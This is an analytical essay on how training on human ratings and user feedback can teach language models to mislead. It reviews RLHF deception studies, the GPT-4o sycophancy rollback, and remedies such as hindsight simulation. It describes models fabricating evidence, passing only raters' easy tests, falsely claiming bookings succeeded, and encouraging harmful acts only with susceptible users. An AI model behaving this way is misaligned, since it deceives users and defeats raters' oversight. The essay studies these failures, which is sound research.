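Before training, the reading policy often generated poor arguments for its wrong answers. They included irrelevant, made-up evidence, or started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, the policy still made up evidence, but the evidence fit the answer. On a question about open-access publishing, it generated what looked like quotations from the article, full of economic statistics. The rater agreed with the wrong answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

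The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing it than on reading it. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. The training rule rewarded programs for passing easy tests, which were the kind that raters wrote.

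Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, part of the difference may come from the policy's explanations. The correctness reward did not encourage the policy to explain itself well, so raters often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving.

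The team then tried to detect the misleading programs from the policy's internal activations. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but the team's detector did little better than guessing on the policy trained with the easy tests. The policy's activations may have contained no clear sign that a program was wrong, since a policy can learn to write code that passes easy tests without representing which programs would fail the harder ones.

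### Flaws in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work but ended up questioning it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment shows little about how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The reward models in the reading experiment were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. They therefore couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The paper reporting the experiment doesn't discuss this choice, though an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage.

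The policy was missing information too. Passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut each one to fit a limit of a few hundred. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its mistakes are unlikely to account for figures this high.

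So on most questions the policy could only guess, and the reward model couldn't penalise a wrong guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with Arena votes, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. By the end, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time before this training.

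They then reran the experiment, giving both the policy and the reward model full passages. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that appeared in the passage from those that didn't. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed close to 50%.

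The full passages can't account for all of the gain, because several things changed at once. To separate the effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the passages to improve, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, the researchers attribute the original decline entirely to the missing passages. This run does not support that, because the change of model or prompts was enough to stop the decline.

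### How much of the finding survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the article approximates a realistic judge. They had not instructed or trained the policy to deceive anyone, and the reward did not explicitly favour deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same.

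The reply is partly right. At a typical reading speed, a rater can read about a fifth of one of these passages in three minutes. But a rater with the passage on screen can search it for a quotation, and the reward model could not. The reply is weaker as a defense of giving the policy shortened passages. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify withholding text from the policy, and in practice an AI system has usually read the document it is answering questions about.

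The reading experiment is a limited test of the theory. In Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent sees everything and could do better work, but training steers it away from that work. The reading policy mostly had no way to do better work, so it could raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. The experiment therefore shows what happens when correctness is out of reach, but it doesn't show whether training favors being right or looking right when a policy can do either.

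Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the measurements of human raters, so those results still stand. Raters who could read the passage approved many more wrong answers from the policy after it was trained than before. The policy had learned to write arguments that scored well with a reward model that had no access to the passage, and the same arguments also convinced people who could have checked them. This is evidence that real raters share some of the reward model's weaknesses, although the size of the effect probably depends on how little information the policy and the reward model had.

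The corrected experiment had no human raters, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more or less convincing. The run with withheld passages can't show this either. Its accuracy stayed flat while the reward apparently still rose, the pattern Wen and colleagues had warned about. Chandna and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking because their definition requires accuracy to fall.

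Higher accuracy can outweigh more convincing errors. Suppose the corrected policy's wrong answers became as persuasive as those in the original study, raising the false-positive rate from 41% to 65%. Before training, 51% of its answers were wrong, so raters would have approved wrong answers in 0.51 × 0.41, or about 21%, of all cases. After training, 28% were wrong, so they would approve wrong answers in 0.28 × 0.65, or about 18%, of cases. Raters would approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot.

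The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has published a corrected version of it. The experiment's code had a similar flaw. It cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. But the critics doubted that these flaws explain most of the effect. The policy received most of the problems in full, and its reward came from a rule that matched raters' verdicts well. It learned to pass the kind of test that raters write, and raters approved more of its wrong programs as a result. The rule was a stand-in for a learned reward model, though, and both experiments used small models that are now well behind the best systems.

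A better test would give the policy everything it needs to answer correctly and train the reward model on judgments from raters with little time. Different raters would then judge answers from before and after training, under both a short and a generous time limit. If the false-positive rate rose only under the short limit, the policy would have learned to make errors that hurried raters miss. If it rose under both, extra time would not be enough for raters to catch the errors.

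## What does user satisfaction reveal about what people value?

User satisfaction looks like a better guide to what people want than the judgments of paid raters, who assess answers to other people's questions. Users know what they were asking for and often have to live with the result. Many products collect their ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. But users judge what they believe happened, and the assistant is often their main source of information about that.

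Consider a travel assistant whose booking tool sometimes fails, a case that Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The user sees the conversation but not the tool. If p is the user's estimate of the probability that they have a ticket, their satisfaction at the end of the conversation is roughly

p × (value of a ticket) + (1 − p) × (value of no ticket)

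If having a ticket is worth 1 to a user and not having one is worth 0, satisfaction equals p, the user's confidence that they have a ticket. When the tool works 60% of the time and the assistant reports every result honestly, satisfaction averages 0.6. If engineers make the tool work 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.9, and 30 more users in every hundred get a ticket. If the tool is left as it was but the assistant always announces success, and users are 95% sure that its announcements are true, satisfaction averages 0.95, although only 60 users in a hundred have a ticket. A developer who compared the two changes on satisfaction alone would choose the assistant that always announces success.

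### Satisfaction as a target and as evidence

A developer can train a system to maximise user satisfaction, or build one that treats satisfaction as evidence about what the user wants. The second kind of system has to infer why a user gave a thumbs-up before it can learn from it.

Suppose that 60% of an assistant's booking attempts succeed, and that 95% of users give a thumbs-up when they think they have a ticket, while 10% do when they know they don't. If the assistant reports failures honestly, a thumbs-up raises the probability that the booking succeeded from 60% to about 93%. If the assistant announces success every time, users with and without tickets are equally pleased, so a thumbs-up leaves the probability at 60%.

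If a user gives a thumbs-up because a system falsely told them it had got their ticket, the rating is still evidence that they wanted the ticket. A learner that took the user's false belief into account could infer this and try harder to get the ticket, whereas a system trained to maximise thumbs-ups learns to report success whether or not it has the ticket.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that offers people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system that maximises its reward would enter the machine, while one that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world, would not. But nobody knows how to write down a utility function for something like making people happy, so the system has to learn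 it from signals such as ratings.

### When the observed reward can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how much a system can learn from a reward that is sometimes false. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

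where C_s, the corruption function, leaves the reward unchanged in some states and distorts it in others. Their examples include a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets. It got a high observed reward while losing every race. For the travel assistant, the states would include "no ticket, but the user thinks there is one", with a true reward of 0 and an observed reward near 1.

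Without further assumptions, the agent can't learn the true reward. Any environment has a possible mirror image in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1, a state worth 0.3 is worth 0.7, and so on, with a corruption function that produces the same observed rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. (Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than one that knows the environment.) Applied to ratings, the theorem means that satisfaction data alone can't establish that satisfied users were well served.

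The paper's positive results therefore assume limited corruption, meaning that the designers can guarantee that certain states are free of corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. The researchers considered assuming instead that observed rewards are never far from true ones, but all of their examples violate this assumption.

Limiting how many states can be corrupt does not by itself guarantee that an agent will do well. The researchers made the problem easier by letting the agent reach any state, stay there, and find good rewards in many places. An agent that pursued the highest observed reward could still miss up to 0.99 of a maximum reward of 1 per step when 100 states could be corrupt. An agent that treated observed reward only as evidence about true reward could do equally badly, because it could not tell which states were corrupt. It would settle on the state that looked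 best, which in the worst case was corrupt.

One remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about a state while in a different one. A robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q others, where q is the maximum number of corrupt viewpoints. If at most one is corrupt, for example, three viewpoints are enough because at least two will be right.

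End-of-chat ratings lack this property because the user rates the conversation while still holding the beliefs it produced. The airline's records would provide an outside view, as would the same user later at the check-in desk. But the theorem suits faulty sensors better than faulty judgement, because raters often share the same mistakes. Everitt and colleagues say that biased human evaluations probably need different assumptions.

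The other remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is good enough, instead of taking the highest. If corrupt states are a fraction f of the total, the best choice of threshold keeps the average regret below

1 − (1 − √f)²

which is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.19 when 1% are. This requires genuinely good states to be much more common than corrupt ones. It also gives up some true reward whenever the highest-scoring state really is the best.

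### Learning what the reward stands for

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is a more detailed version of treating reward as evidence. A person with an unknown utility function observes the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's utility. The agent may receive a different reward if it has tampered with its sensor. It uses the reward it receives to update its probabilities for the possible utility functions, and it values each action by the utility it expects after the update.

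Surprisingly, this makes no difference to the agent's behaviour. Once the agent has received a reward of 1, it considers only utility functions that give the current state a utility of 1. Its expected utility therefore always equals the reward it receives, and it chooses the same actions as an agent that simply maximises reward.

The paper illustrates this with a chess agent that considers two possible utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, gives losing a utility of −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives it +1. Both give a neutral outcome 0. The agent can choose evidence for the goal that is easiest to satisfy by losing on purpose and setting its sensor to report 1. That report would be impossible under the first function, so the agent concludes that the second is correct and that losing was worth 1.

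Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. It may take an action only if its predictions of the rewards it will see match what its current beliefs about utility imply. In the losing state, those beliefs imply a one-in-three chance of a reward of 1, but the altered sensor makes it certain, so the rule forbids the action. For permitted actions, the researchers prove that the value becomes

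sum of (probability of outcome) × (probability of utility function) × (utility of that outcome)

using the probabilities from before the reward arrives. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral outcome. The agent can still learn from rewards it did not arrange. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

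The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the agent's predictions of reward agree with its beliefs about utility whenever the sensor is working, and that at least one permitted action exists. To justify learning from the reward, the researchers also assume that the sensor gives false readings only if the agent deliberately causes them.

That last assumption doesn't hold for users of an assistant. In the model, the person giving the reward sees the true state of the world, and the error occurs on the way to the agent. The traveller without a ticket doesn't see the true state. A mistaken belief could count as another kind of false reading, but people also form mistaken beliefs when nobody is deceiving them. For example, the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

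The rule would still help in some cases, such as when the agent is sure that the user wants a real ticket, because predicting a high reward for a false confirmation would then violate the rule. But if the agent's initial beliefs include the possibility that people simply value agreement, it can predict approval for flattery and remain consistent, so the rule offers little protection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

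The best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a problem in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also appeared to make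 sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the new reward, so the test could show that users approved of the model but was a poor check on whether the model deserved their approval.

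Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI says this was because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

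By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped to cause the problem, but it also helped to expose it once OpenAI's staff were interpreting it alongside other signs instead of training the model to increase it.

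In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. With time, users would discover that some of their beliefs were false, such as a belief in a ticket that does not exist, but other false beliefs might last for years. For example, someone whom an assistant encouraged to end a friendship may never find out how an apology would have gone.

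In the second post, on 2 May, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. It added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and add an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than people sometimes assume. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its posts included measurements separating the effect of the new reward signal from that of the other changes. Reward models trained on paid raters' choices can also favour agreement, so removing the thumbs-up data might not have removed the sycophancy.

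### Training against simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user feedback by making it the only reward. They started with a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, using a method that learns from single labelled replies instead of pairs. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

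Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the therapy setting, simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to provide it. Results were similar with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

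At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so they reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The researchers report that this still happened when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

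Invented approval rates show why training favours this:

| Policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy gains only 1.2 points over sound advice, but it has the highest average, so a sufficiently thorough optimiser will find it. It is also hard to notice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and one trained with 2% susceptible users.

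Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. With a user, the model can draw on earlier messages or a memory of past conversations, which can contain a lot about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With bookings, this filter stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

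All of this feedback came from simulated users who rated consistently and often, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They also call one part of the advice setting unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users when their feedback is clear. It can't show how many real users would reward harmful replies, or whether a model would still learn from their ratings if the data were noisier.

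### Better ratings for worse advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with human participants. The team first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, all chosen because the community had decided that they had. The models still endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

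The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns. The table compares the sycophantic condition with the non-sycophantic one.

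| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | up 62% | up 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% | down 21% | down 10% |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A model trained on those ratings would learn to make people less willing to apologise. Neither a warmer style nor labelling the reply as AI-generated significantly changed participants' judgements.

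This failure differs from the false booking because the assistant did not have to invent any facts, and participants could read everything it wrote. But they did not know the other person's side of the story or what an apology would have achieved, so a rating given straight after the conversation can't reflect either.

The experiments are a limited test of whether satisfaction misleads. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they did it. The community's verdict provided a rough standard for the imagined conflicts, but the real ones had no such standard, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had instructed the comparison model in the imagined conflicts to be critical but polite. Part of the gap may therefore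 come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing.

The high ratings may also reflect something people value. Being on someone's side is part of what friends do, and a person might reasonably want comfort after an argument. But the same person may also want to keep the relationship, and a single rating can't show how they would weigh the two.

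### Who gives feedback, and what silence means

Most users give no feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained any feedback in the user's messages. Much of it was as short as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". Developers who use only the conversations with feedback therefore learn only from users who chose to respond.

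The effect on the figures is easy to calculate:

odds of a thumbs-up among responses = odds of satisfaction among all users × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied ones click a rating button. The developer receives 14 thumbs-ups and 24 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 37% for a product that satisfied 70% of its users.

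The developer could still compare versions if the response rates stayed the same, but a new version can change who responds. If flattery makes satisfied users more enthusiastic and 5% of them now click, the developer receives 35 thumbs up and 24 thumbs down. Approval rises from 37% to 59%, although no more users are satisfied than before.

Developers can't treat silence as approval or disapproval, because a user who gives no feedback may be content, may have given up, or may have been unable to tell whether the answer was right. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including difficulty verifying the output. Users whom the assistant has deceived may also stay silent because they don't know there is anything to report.

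Users give little feedback partly because the tools for giving it are poorly designed. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms. Sharma and colleagues found that 20 people gave more frequent and more useful feedback with a chat interface designed to reduce the four barriers than with ordinary ChatGPT.

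Lambert suggests also using implicit feedback, such as closing the tab, asking for another version or writing an angry message. This covers people who never click a button, but it is harder to interpret. Someone may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed.

Surveying a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply would solve most of the selection problem, but it would not correct users' mistaken beliefs. In the travel example, even if every user answered the survey, almost all of them would still say they were satisfied, although the assistant had booked tickets for only 60% of them.

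### Where satisfaction is hard to replace

User feedback remains attractive because it costs the developer almost nothing, arrives continuously, and concerns the tasks that people actually bring to the product. Paid raters are a stand-in for users, and Lambert describes RLHF as relying on the hope that raters' judgements in a controlled setting match what users want later. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

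User feedback also captures how preferences differ between people. Frik and colleagues cite results from PRISM, the dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries, showing that rankings of models varied between individuals, groups and contexts, and that average scores concealed the preferences of minorities. A developer who wants to know whether a particular person likes short answers or dry humour has few options besides asking them or observing what they choose.

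Satisfaction is most reliable when the user can see everything that matters. Someone who asks for a poem to read for pleasure can read the whole poem, and whether they enjoy it is most of what matters. A rater with a literature degree might find it sentimental, but the user would not be wrong to like it. Satisfaction is less reliable for a booking, a medical question or advice about a quarrel, because much of what matters lies outside the conversation or has not happened yet.

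Many requests involve both kinds of quality. A traveller can judge whether the assistant was polite and suggested a convenient flight, while the airline's system can confirm that the ticket exists. A single thumbs-up button combines these judgements, so a pleasant tone can make up for a missing ticket in the rating. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which feedback about particular parts of a system was more useful for improving it than feedback about the overall output. Separate questions would let a developer train on the user's taste and check the booking against the airline's records.

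## What happens to learned preferences when an improvement turns out to be illusory?

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends one and the shopper gives the conversation a thumbs-up, but the television that arrives has only 4K. The shopper can quickly revise their opinion of the advice, but the chatbot keeps giving the same kind of advice because its reward model and policy have already been trained using ratings like that thumbs-up.

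After the developer fits the reward model, it keeps giving high scores to confident claims about 8K until someone collects new ratings and fits it again. The policy no longer uses the reward model once training is over, so correcting or even deleting the reward model doesn't change the chatbot's answers. To change them, the developer has to retrain the policy or replace it, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but a policy trained with it still needs retraining.

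The shopper's underlying preference for 8K need not have changed when the set arrived. The delivery changed their belief about which recommendation would get them 8K, and this affects how a developer should treat the old ratings.

### Adding new ratings to old ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000 old comparisons between an embellished answer and an honest one, and people chose the embellished answer in 70% of them. The developer then collects new comparisons from people who know how the advice turned out, and 80% of these favour the honest answer. The simplest approach is to put all the comparisons together and fit the reward model again. After N new comparisons, the embellished answer has 700 + 0.2N votes and the honest one has 300 + 0.8N. They draw level when

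N = 400 / 0.6, or about 667

| New comparisons | Votes, embellished to honest | Score lead of embellished answer | Share of embellished answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 to 300 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 300 | 760 to 540 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 600 | 820 to 780 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 800 | 860 to 940 | −0.09 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 900 to 1,100 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,900 | −0.55 | 0.4% |

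The last column uses the exact solution for penalised training, with β at 0.1 and a starting policy that produces each kind of answer half the time. After 300 new comparisons, the embellished answer has lost more than half its lead, but a policy trained on the new scores would still embellish 97% of the time. Most of the change in behaviour happens when the votes are almost evenly split.

If the developer discarded the old comparisons, the honest answer would have a majority among just 21 new ones 99.9% of the time. But the old comparisons also contain preferences that no outcome has overturned, such as a liking for clear wording, and collecting those again would be expensive. If each old comparison instead counted as a tenth of a new one, the reversal would come sooner than at full weight, after about 67 new comparisons, though the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

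### Old ratings as records of what people expected

Pooling treats old and new votes as measurements of the same quantity. A better description is that the old votes recorded what people expected to get and the new ones recorded what they got:

lead in old ratings = lead in hindsight + illusion

The old votes put the embellished answer ahead by 0.85, and the new ones put it behind by 1.39, so the illusion added about 2.23 to its score. Votes from a thousand people who believed the same false claim gave a very precise estimate of the combined effect of real quality and illusion, but little information about how much of it was illusion.

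The ranking reverses sooner if the developer allowed for larger illusions. Suppose the developer assumes, before seeing any outcomes, that such illusions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the score scale. If 80% of new comparisons favour the honest answer, then by Bayes' rule the most probable hindsight lead switches to that answer after about 11 of them. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the switch takes about 42. Ruling out any illusion is equivalent to pooling, and the switch then takes 667.

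This approach also makes the old data more useful. If the illusion comes from a recognisable feature, such as confident claims that the user can't check, the developer can use conversations with known outcomes to estimate how much the feature inflates ratings, then subtract that amount elsewhere. A few outcomes of advice about televisions could then correct ratings of advice about laptops, provided that the feature misleads people equally in both. The developer needs outcomes for this because ratings alone don't show whether raters were right to reward a feature such as length.

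Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal version of the distinction. Let s be the actual state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and let z be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. EU(s, z) is the benefit a user can expect if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would. Then:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from the user's beliefs

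hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from a separate model of the world

Both formulas use the same user preferences. A false claim changes z, which the user's beliefs depend on, so it can raise the foresight value by making good states seem likely. It can affect the hindsight value only through what the user does next, such as buying the wrong set.

Suppose none of the TVs on sale has 8K. Buying an 8K TV would be worth 1 to the user, buying any other TV is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a TV has 8K and the user is 95% sure it does, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot says that no TV qualifies, the user buys nothing and both values are 0. Ordinary ratings therefore favour the false claim, while hindsight ratings favour the honest answer.

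Treating old ratings as expectations assumes that people's tastes stayed the same. Someone who got the 8K TV they asked for and then found that they didn't care about resolution was not mistaken about the product. Hindsight ratings also contain errors, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. These errors average out over many users if bad luck affects honest and embellished advice equally often.

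### Retraining a policy that already embellishes

Even with a corrected reward model, the result depends on which policy retraining starts from. The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, so if retraining starts from the policy that learned to embellish, the penalty makes that habit harder to remove.

In the example, the first round of training left the odds of an embellished answer at (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Suppose the developer now fits a reward model to the hindsight comparisons alone, so that the honest answer leads by 1.39, and retrains from the embellishing policy. The new odds of an embellished answer are

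(7/3)^10 × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the odds against the honest answer are still about 1,200 to 1. The model gives the honest answer more than half the time only if β is below about 0.16. If the developer instead goes back to the original policy, which gave each answer half the time, the model gives the honest answer more than half the time at any β, and 80% of the time when β is 1.

The formula leaves out another difficulty. Reinforcement learning can make an answer more probable only after the policy has produced it, and this policy produces an honest answer about once in 4,800 attempts. Restarting from the original policy avoids both problems, which may partly explain why it was the most robust choice in the simulations of repeated RLHF.

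### Training with simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to record their regret is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues (*Findings of the ACL*, July 2026) therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model generates what follows, and a judge rates the conversation in light of that outcome.

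Their main test was an online shop. In each conversation, a customer needed a product with a particular feature and had three options, whose features only the chatbot could see. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer, worked out the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to fine-tune two smaller Llama models, with both PPO and DPO. With "partial hindsight", the judge learned only whether the purchase met the requirement.

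The researchers scored each decision for true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the only two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one about 0.77.

Llama 2 trained with PPO on immediate ratings left simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with partial hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the three televisions had 8K, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

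The effects reached beyond shopping. After ordinary training on shopping conversations, a Llama 3 model's accuracy at spotting invented content in answers fell from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training instead, it was 58%. A developer who finds an illusory improvement in one product may therefore have to check others for the same problem.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people recruited online, split evenly between them. Participants asked about a product's features or price and received replies that the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers received no further information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

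| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, well within the standard error of about 0.14, and the model that did customers more harm scored slightly higher. When customers rated the service again in hindsight, the hindsight-trained model led by more than a full point. Rating the service twice did not by itself make people harsher, since ratings of the hindsight-trained model barely changed.

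Liang and colleagues also found that, with the hindsight-trained model, people's immediate ratings correlated with how well they had actually done (p = 0.0005). They found no significant correlation for the ordinary model (p = 0.47). Training on immediate ratings can make them less reliable, so a developer can't measure their reliability once and assume it will hold.

Hindsight was unusually easy in this task because each customer had one firm requirement, and a single fact settled whether the purchase met it. That fact also decided whether the utility score was negative, so the second rating was likely to follow utility closely. The exercise took about five minutes, and participants did not have to live with the television afterward. No single fact could settle whether career advice was good in the same way. The researchers also trained the two models separately, so the study does not measure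 how much hindsight feedback it would take to reverse a habit a model had already learned.

### Judges and outcomes that are themselves simulated

People rated the finished models, but all the training data came from a language model. To check this judge, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Agreement in all ten is encouraging but not very precise evidence, since a judge that was right 80% of the time would achieve it about once in nine attempts. The check may not test how the judge responds to a simulated outcome, because people chose between two shops after talking to both chatbots, and the description doesn't mention a simulated outcome.

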